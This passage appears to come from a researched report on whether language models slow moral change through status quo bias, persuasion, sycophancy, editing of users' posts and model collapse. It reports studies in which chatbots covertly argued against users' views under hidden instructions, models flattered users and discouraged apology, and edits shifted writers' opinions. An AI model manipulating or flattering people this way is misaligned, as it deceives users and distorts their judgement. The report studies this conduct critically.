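The environmental studies show that a model's opinions can differ from its advice. In the German comparison, most models expressed more concern for the environment than the average adult. In the Waterloo study, chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were buying them. The German study hints at the same contrast. When Kunkel and colleagues asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, most models answered between €50 and €200, well below the German Environment Agency's €300 estimate of the damage. Eleven models gave answers of up to €100, roughly the range of prices in the European market for emission permits, which averaged about €73 in 2025. But green attitudes did not always go with timid advice, since several models also recommended household changes that would cut emissions substantially.

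No study has yet measured opinion and status quo bias in the same models on the same moral issues, but the two could conflict or reinforce each other. Suppose a model supports same-sex marriage when asked for its opinion, and also favours whatever law is in force. If a state legislator had asked it in 2010 whether to introduce a bill legalising same-sex marriage, its opinion and its bias would have conflicted. It might have described the arguments sympathetically and then recommended waiting for more public support. If a legislator asked the same model in 2026 about repealing the law, it would firmly recommend keeping it, because its opinion and its bias would both favour that.

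A bias of this kind favours whatever arrangement is in place, whether it is a reform from last year or a custom from the last century. In the Waterloo figures, adoption alone raises approval of the same measure from 34% to 70%. The bias would therefore delay the adoption of new norms and then make them harder to reverse. Many norms, such as how much grown children owe their parents, change without being formally adopted, and it is unclear what a model would treat as the existing arrangement in those cases.

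### When caution is sensible

Favouring what exists is often good advice. A policy that has run for years is known to be workable, and people have made plans around it. Introducing or repealing a policy takes money and political effort, so two questions with the same trade-offs are slightly different decisions when the status quo differs. A driver who already owns an electric car probably has somewhere to charge it, which is a good reason to recommend another. Wynes himself says that favouring the status quo might be very good in areas such as proven medical advice, but that climate is different because change is needed there.

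*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people rely on mental shortcuts because they work in many situations, and that removing them from models would require someone to choose which ones to remove. The paper suggests judging each bias by how well it works in practice. By that standard, a preference for inaction could be valuable when a model knows little about the person asking, which is usually the case. For example, most people would worry more about an assistant that was equally ready to tell strangers to leave their marriages or stay in them than about one that favored staying.

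This defence can justify a moderate advantage for existing policies, but that advantage should shrink when the benefits of change are large and the downsides of trying it are small. It does not explain why people in the helping questions were almost unaffected by whether they had to act, while the models went from about 50% to 99%. Nor does it justify answers that change when "Should I do this?" becomes "Should I not do this?", since the person asking faces the same choice.

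## Whether models move their users' moral views

A model's outlook can affect moral change only if people ask it moral questions and then move towards its answers. Most experiments on this tested political opinions, and nearly all used models that researchers had told to persuade.

### How often moral questions come up

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Only a small share of what they do concerns morals. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analyzed 1.5 million conversations. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% of messages in the study asked for advice or information, but Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI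 Study Finds* reports that 1.9% were about relationships, feelings or personal reflection. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would still be nearly 48 million.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these requests. Ethics was one of several smaller categories, so it was the main topic of at most about 1.4% of all conversations. But this undercounts moral questions, because requests in other categories can also be moral, such as whether to leave a sick partner.

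Politics comes up about as often as personal guidance. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The share touching on these subjects rose to about 10% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* defined political conversations more narrowly and found that only 3% of them ended in advice. Most people wanted an explanation or a summary, which can still favour one side.

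Young people may rely on models for personal matters more than older people do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from one. If the panel studies of opinion are right, young users' views are also the most likely to change permanently.

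### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asked 1,506 people about the effects of social media on society. Some wrote a post on the subject with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society. Among people who had no opinionated assistant, about as many said it is good as said it is not (33%).

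Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested the same idea with 2,582 people and published the results in *Science Advances* in 2026. The abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports that participants' attitudes converged towards the assistant's position. The issues listed in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* include two plainly moral ones, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, along with standardised testing in schools. Attitudes shifted by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

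Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, which the researchers attribute to people writing the biased view themselves. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who write with an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and extending the ones on the screen, which could explain the shift. Someone writing about the death penalty might therefore never think of the argument they would have come up with alone.

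The researchers had deliberately biased these assistants and measured attitudes soon after the writing task. The experiments show that people can absorb a slant without noticing it, but not how large an ordinary assistant's slant is or how long its effect lasts.

### Moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgement directly. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about others.

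When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only about half of the participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and it was 4.67 two weeks later. The paper describes the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. The chatbot had much less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

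A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people repeat a questionnaire, and this drift could be mistaken for persuasion. The neutral conversations cannot rule this out, because ratings in that condition already averaged about 5.5, so upward and downward drift would have cancelled out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that separate analyses excluded this explanation, but a larger study in which the chatbot argued fixed positions would be more convincing.

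### Persuasion and how fast it fades

Studies of political persuasion are far larger, and Teng and colleagues summarise two well-known ones. In 2024, Costello and colleagues used conversations with GPT-4 to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and another team found GPT-4 more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponents. In a later review of nine trials, belief in conspiracy theories fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. But conspiracy theories are factual claims, so evidence can refute them in a way that it cannot refute a belief about what children owe their parents.

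Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI or a person, and rate it again. Across the paper's first two studies, the AI models moved people 13.9 points further than a non-political chat did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points in the first study, even though they had chosen the issues and could win cash prizes.

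The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. They averaged 294 words a reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. On a moral issue, a model might help one side simply by producing more arguments for it, whether or not they were good.

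Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Of those participants, 2,782 rated the same positions again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. The effect faded as one would expect from Kiley and Vaisey's panel studies, in which most adults drifted back to a settled view. But a small part of the models' effect did last, even though it came from a single conversation.

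People who change their answer to a survey also may not change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared models and persuasion strategies and found no correlation between how much they changed attitudes and how much they changed behaviour. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst way to get them to act. In Hackenburg's study, an AI model raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

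### A slanted assistant in everyday use

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

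Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical referendum on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden persuasion would produce a change of about 1 percentage point and the open conversation a change of about 21.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but did not change their views more. Even so, the group rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did and was less willing to keep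 using it.

These results are reassuring about a company slipping one opinion into unrelated conversations. But an outdated or cautious outlook affects a model's answers when users raise the subject themselves. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to this case. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

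A model's influence then depends heavily on how often a user raises the subject. On the researchers' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, or one in 2,500. At that rate, a user who has ten conversations a week would discuss it about once every five years on average. Models therefore probably have little direct influence on most people's views of such issues, although they could have more on everyday questions about family, work and honesty.

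A model may shift users' moral views just by giving its answer, without arguing for it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the system disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with a biased system also made their own judgements more biased. People probably defer more readily about ambiguous faces than about moral questions, so the study shows a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how strongly it affects moral views.

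### When the model agrees with the user

A model can also keep people's views from changing by telling them they are right. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

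Three experiments with 2,405 people measured how sycophantic replies affect the people who receive them. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was more willing to disagree. The sycophantic model raised their ratings of how right they were by about 25% and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by about 10%. People still preferred the sycophantic models and trusted them more. In another experiment, believing that the reply came from a human rather than an AI made no difference.

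Anthropic found a lower rate in real use. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where users sought guidance, though the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Cheng's team counted every endorsement of an action, whereas Anthropic looked for unwarranted agreement or praise. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems, and the rate for that subject halved, although other changes to the models may have contributed.

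A sycophantic model would affect moral change differently from one that pulls users towards its own view. Suppose two mothers in 2004 have just learned that their sons are gay, and one is inclined to accept it while the other is not. A model with an old-fashioned outlook would pull both towards disapproval. A sycophantic model would reinforce what each already thought, leaving average opinion unchanged. That reinforcement would slow change if the disapproving mother would otherwise have talked to a friend who disagreed with her, but it could also help the accepting mother hold out against disapproving relatives.

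In the earlier equation for the spread of a norm, sycophancy would weaken both s, the norm's advantage in attracting people, and D, the pull of the majority. If it halved both, each round of change would be half as large, but the same norms would eventually win, because the tipping point depends only on the ratio of s to D. Nobody has measured whether sycophancy weakens s and D equally.

The Reddit results suggest that it can also loosen norms. The forum's verdicts reflect what its members now think people owe each other, and a model that excuses half of the people they condemn makes that standard easier to ignore.

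The two kinds of influence also need different remedies. A developer can reduce sycophancy by training a model to challenge its users, but the model then has to challenge them from some moral position. Reducing sycophancy could therefore give the model's own moral position more influence. A developer worried about both would have to consider which views the model argues for as well as how readily it disagrees.

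### Models that edit what people write to each other

People who don't use models can still encounter their slant, because others use models to polish their posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, told nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics without changing the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to feminism, gun control and legal abortion, but less favourable to atheism. When asked directly, the models gave answers favourable to atheism, so their answers did not always predict the effect of their edits.

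To estimate what this does to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model in which people balance their original opinion against those of their contacts. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). An edit changes an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the position towards which the language model pulls and m is the share of the original opinion that survives. If everyone's posts go through the language model, everyone is equally stubborn, and influence between people is balanced, the average opinion settles at

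$$\bar{x}=\frac{\lambda\bar{x}_0+(1-\lambda)(1-m)\nu}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

Here $\bar{x}_0$ is the average of people's original opinions and λ is the weight people give to their own.

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.4 and a language model pulls posts towards 0.8, with each edited post giving 90% weight to the user's own opinion (m = 0.9). Editing everyone's posts once raises the average opinion expressed to 0.44. If people give 30% weight to their original opinions (λ = 0.3) and the rest to the edited posts they read, the average opinion settles at about 0.476. This is nearly twice as far from where it started, because people respond to edited posts and the language model then edits their replies. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users letting a language model edit their posts on abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one.

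The same equation shows how such editing could slow moral change. If people's original opinions rise from 0.4 to 0.5 while the language model's position stays at 0.8, the population's average rises from 0.476 to 0.557, an increase of about 0.08 instead of 0.10. A language model with a fixed position can therefore slow change even when that position is ahead of the public's.

The calculation assumes that readers take edited posts as the writer's real opinion. This is at least plausible, since *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that writing with AI changes how others perceive the writer and the writer's views. The simulations also assume that everyone who uses the editing tool uses it for every post. LinkedIn offered such a tool for more than two years but has since withdrawn it.

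A platform can also change which side a model favors. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind a feature on X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. They had Grok explain 39 posts from each side of the abortion debate and classified the claims it made. Most of its claims about anti-abortion posts supported the anti-abortion side, but only 35% of its claims about pro-choice posts supported the pro-choice side. The researchers traced the difference to one instruction, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was not statistically significant on either of their two measures.

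### Weeks and months, but not years

Few of the experiments measured people's views again later:

| Study | Subject | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements, argued towards leniency | −0.50 on a nine-point scale | −0.67 after two weeks |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 after five to ten months |

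Only one of the three follow-ups measured moral judgements, and it was the smallest and shortest. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations, but these were about climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation. The longest exposure so far is eight weeks, in the basic income experiment, and the longest follow-up is ten months, for policy opinions. No study has tracked the moral views of a whole population over several years of using these models.

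Longer experiments on individuals would answer only part of the question. Someone assigned to avoid chatbots still talks to friends who use them and reads posts that a model has edited, so comparing users with non-users would miss any influence that spreads between people. Researchers would need to compare whole communities that adopted the models at different times, and to start before nearly everyone uses them.

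## What happens when model-written text is learned from again

A model's influence can outlast the model if later models learn from text it wrote. People publish some of that text on the web and in books, where developers collect it for training. People also pick up wording from models and use it in text they write alone. Users' ratings of answers also guide post-training. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* points out that developers treat these ratings as independent evidence of what people want, although models may already have influenced the raters. The ratings may also be very noisy, since *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that feedback from real chats did not always lead to better answers.

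Developers also have models write training text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests ways of rephrasing web pages in formats such as tutorials, and one setup produced about 10.5 million documents. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models shifted the opinions in social media posts even when told to keep the writer's meaning. Rephrasing web pages could shift the opinions in them in the same way.

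*Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes a technical loop, in which models learn from models, from a social loop, in which people read model-written text and keep or discard parts of it. The social loop can change a community's language even if the model is never retrained.

### How much of the web models have written

About 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, according to the best current estimate. The estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which used 5.1 million pages from the web archive Common Crawl. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

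Software that detects model-written text makes mistakes in both directions. If a is the true share of pages with model-written text, s the share of those pages that the detector catches, and e the share of human pages it wrongly flags, then it flags

$$f = s\,a + e\,(1-a)$$

Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 80% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 2% of pages are model-written, it flags 6.5%, more than three times too many. If 24% are, it flags 23%, because the two errors nearly cancel. If 50% are, it flags only 42.5%. An uncorrected count would therefore overstate the share of model-written pages when it is low and understate its growth.

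Visokay and colleagues corrected for detection errors using labelled samples and pages from before 2022, when nearly every page flagged as model-written must have been flagged by mistake. Error rates also vary by language and type of site. One of their two detectors caught only about 15% of model-written text in languages other than English, so they used it only for English.

The model-written pages are mostly on sites that few other sites link to. Among the most widely linked sites, such as those of Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained model-written text, compared with 27.5% among the least linked. The two least-linked groups, which include a French roofing contractor and a Louisville dog-walking service, account for about 79% of the increase since December 2021. A roofer's page probably has little effect on moral norms, whether a person or a model wrote it. Newspapers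 matter more. An audit cited by Visokay and colleagues found model-written text in roughly 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local outlets.

These figures don't measure the share of a new model's training text that came from older models. They count pages or articles rather than words, and they include pages and articles that a person wrote and a model only edited. Developers also select and weight the text they collect.

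### Model vocabulary in writing and speech

Academic prose has changed measurably. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gathers estimates of language model use, based on how often words that models overuse appear. At least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, were probably processed with a language model. By September 2024, an estimated 22% of the text in computer science papers and 9% in mathematics papers was model-modified. Estimates for peer reviews at AI conferences range from 6.5% to 16.9% of the text.

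These changes in wording don't seem to have narrowed what scientists write about. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796, including "underscore" and "establish", became significantly more frequent after 2022, while 199 plainer words such as "good" and "happen" declined. But the range of topics mostly followed earlier trends. Biomedical papers appeared to become more alike after 2022, largely because journals had standardised their licensing notices and lists of contributors.

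A writer can paste a model's words without adopting them, so speech is a better test of whether people pick them up. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, examined about 737,000 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. They estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, speakers said "delve" about 44% more often than that estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically credible for only 13.

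Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time.

Other studies found smaller effects in speech. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) found words favoured by models in conference talks, but fewer than in abstracts. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in some of these words in unscripted speech, but no significant rise in "delve". That study did not estimate what would have happened without the models, and some of the words were already becoming more common.

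The later history of "delve" suggests that habits people pick up from models don't always last. Its use in science and technology podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to about 15% below the level expected without ChatGPT. By then people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of ChatGPT, and a newer model had become free to use. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. So models can change how a population talks within two years, and at least some of the change reverses when the models change or people notice it. Moral views may change more slowly in either direction, since people are more likely to have reasons they would defend for their moral views than for their choice of words.

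### Why rare content disappears first

Repeated training on model-written text can also remove content. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this effect "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. At first, models lose the rarest parts of the original text. Later, their output looks little like the original and is often much less varied.

In one experiment, researchers further trained a small language model of 125 million parameters on a set of Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement set of the same size, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process for several generations. They measured each model's perplexity, which is how badly it predicts real text. The first model's perplexity was 34. When later generations saw none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also saw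 a random 10% of the originals, it rose only slightly.

Part of the explanation is chance. If a view appears in a share q of a model's output, and the next model learns from M pieces of that output, the probability that the view is missing altogether is

$$(1-q)^M$$

When a model learns from 1,000 pieces of text written by the previous model, a view found in one piece in a thousand has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single round, while a view found in 5% of them has practically no chance of vanishing. A model that learns only from the previous model's output cannot recover a view that has already vanished.

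Chance alone matters little for a real training set, because a view found in one document in a million still appears thousands of times among billions of documents. A consistent tilt towards common answers matters more. Suppose each generation of models raises the odds in favour of the majority view to the power of 1.2. A view found in 20% of the text starts with odds of 4 to 1 against it. After one generation the odds are 5.3 to 1 and its share is 15.9%. After five generations its share is about 3%. The tilt has the same effect as conformist transmission among people.

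New moral positions are vulnerable because they start out rare. The early arguments for same-sex marriage were a tiny share of writing about marriage. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) links model collapse to value lock-in, arguing that collapse would make dominant viewpoints more over-represented with each generation. But the drift need not be towards the past or the majority. The same paper describes an experiment in which GPT-2 started from a balanced set of American news, was trained repeatedly on its own output, and came to favour right-leaning media.

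### Whether fresh human text prevents it

Most researchers now agree that the worst forms of collapse are avoidable. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of collapse in the literature. They object that many of the alarming results assume developers throw away all earlier data and train each new model only on the previous model's output, which no leading developer does. They still consider the loss of rare content a real threat.

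Researchers agree less about what happens when developers keep old human text and add model-written text to it. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some studies found that errors stop growing when data accumulate, while others argue that accumulation only delays collapse and that every round needs fresh human text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast when a model's coverage of rare content will fall below a chosen level, and allows for the possibility that coverage later recovers.

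The earlier example shows how much fresh text can help. Suppose people write 76% of each new training set, and 20% of them hold the minority view. The previous model writes the other 24% and exaggerates the majority view as before. The minority view's share of the training text then settles at about 18.7% instead of falling towards zero.

This protection depends on people writing independently of the models. If people who consult models move towards the majority view, the share of independent human text also falls, and filtering out every model-written page would not restore it. Filtering is also difficult on the open web. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing methods for preventing collapse assume that developers control the loop, know which model wrote the text, or have labels to check it against.

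Protecting rare content can also conflict with keeping a model up to date. The easiest way to be sure that people wrote the training text is to use text from before 2022. Older text preserves the minority views of its time, but it can't contain moral positions that appeared later. A developer who relied on it to avoid model collapse would therefore increase the lag between the model's training text and current norms.

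### Similar answers from different models

Text from many different models would be less of a problem if the models disagreed more. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues this, but several studies suggest that models are rather alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers. In its best-known example, most models asked for a metaphor involving time replied that time is a river.

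Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with newer models. Their 15 models compared time to a river in 80.5% of answers, but the rest contained many less common comparisons, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also object to the original study's measure of similarity, which rated 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas as highly similar, simply because both answered the same request. Pairs in the original study were rated highly similar two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

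They also criticised the original study for having no human comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides one, and found that models' answers were more alike than people's in every language tested. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that stories written by ten models were also more alike than stories written by people.

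Models may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models were asked for unusual uses for objects such as a shoe, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

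Tests that ask for metaphors or uses for a shoe are weak evidence about morals. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) tested moral judgements and found that pairs of leading models agreed with each other 91% of the time, while the three best-scoring models agreed with the majority of human judges 88% to 89% of the time. Even when the models reached the same verdict as people, they often gave different moral grounds. The high agreement may partly reflect easy cases, and models can differ widely on contested subjects, as Qwen and Mistral's model did on China.

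### The mathematics of the lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to study how users and models influence each other. Its central idea is that users and models each treat their own views, repeated back by the other, as if they were independent evidence.

In the mathematical model, N agents try to estimate an unknown quantity μ, and each makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in every round. An agent's private estimate is the average of its own measurements. Its combined belief also includes what it hears from others. The trust matrix W lists how much weight each agent gives each other agent, where $w_{ij}=0$ means that agent i ignores agent j and $w_{ij}=1$ means that i takes j's stated confidence at face value. Confidence then grows according to

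$$q_{i,t+1}=p_{i,t+1}+\sum_j w_{ij}\,q_{j,t}$$

where p is the confidence an agent has earned from its own measurements and q is the confidence it has in its combined belief. The combined belief is the average of the agent's private estimate and the beliefs it hears, weighted by these amounts of confidence.

One agent is the language model and the other N − 1 are its users, who do not talk to each other. The language model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the language model's belief a weight of λ₂. The outcome depends on whether the product

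$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

is greater than 1.

Suppose N = 101, so that there are 100 users, and both trust values are 0.1. If every user becomes more confident by one unit, the language model counts a tenth of a unit from each, or ten units in all. Each user then counts a tenth of those ten units and gets back one. Because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, the echo stays the same size. If both trust values are 0.09, the echo returns at 0.81 times its strength and dies away, while at 0.11 it returns at 1.21 times its strength and keeps growing.

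The theorem is that if the product is at most 1, every agent's combined belief approaches the truth. If the product is greater than 1, the combined beliefs settle on a false value with probability 1, because the echoes of early measurements outweigh all later ones. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate, but its proof concerns the combined belief. Private estimates approach the truth however much the agents trust each other.)

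A false value can still be very close to the truth. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.11, the paper's equations imply that the group's final error would typically be only 2% to 3% of the usual error in a single measurement, because the group averages about 20 rounds of everyone's measurements before new ones stop affecting its estimate.

The threshold may also be harder to cross in practice than it looks. For fixed trust values, the product grows with the number of users, so lock-in would seem certain with a million users. But if the model gave those users the same total weight as one user, λ₁ would be one millionth and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the model more than their own experience. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as groups grow.

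Applying the result to moral change is harder, because the model treats μ as a fixed fact. Its agents give their oldest measurement as much weight as their newest, which makes sense for the height of a mountain but not for a changing norm. If μ moved steadily for twenty years, someone who never consulted a language model would end up believing the value from about ten years earlier. In the same equations, feedback below the threshold would add a roughly constant further delay, while feedback above it would eventually stop beliefs from moving. This describes how lock-in could happen, but the trust values that real users and developers give each other are unknown.

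### Simulated believers and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the numbers with written opinions. One hundred agents, each played by OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-Nano, started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which could see the group's opinions, and then updated their own. The four topics were:

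- whether public discourse had become stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016
- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring

Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The average opinion on Ginsburg moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. The result held across eight runs.

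The instructions made this outcome more likely. Agents were told that the authority had expertise, asked for opinions of fewer than ten words, and forbidden to call the issue complex. The authority had to choose one existing opinion rather than report the range of opinions. Agents received no new evidence and did not talk to each other. One model played every part, so the agents may also have drifted towards that model's own opinion. The simulation therefore shows that the feedback loop can produce agreement among copies of a language model, which is weak evidence about people.

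The study's evidence from people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Qiu and colleagues used models to extract the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to lie in the tree.

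They tested whether diversity in users' messages fell over time, and whether its trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new version caused it. The main results were mixed:

| Diversity of users' concepts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, value-laden concepts | Rose | Fell |
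| Trend over the year, all concepts | Fell | Fell |
| Bend at version switches, value-laden concepts | Downwards at both | Downwards at the only one tested |

For one of the two GPT-3.5 switches, the result was not statistically significant on some measures, and one measure showed an upward bend. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed lower diversity after switches, but only two of the declines were significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

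Even a clear drop in diversity would be hard to interpret as moral lock-in, because the measure tracks the subjects people raise rather than the positions they take. Messages from users split evenly over legal abortion would count as less diverse than messages from users who discussed abortion, euthanasia and divorce and agreed about all three. A new model version could also change what people ask about simply by being better at some tasks.

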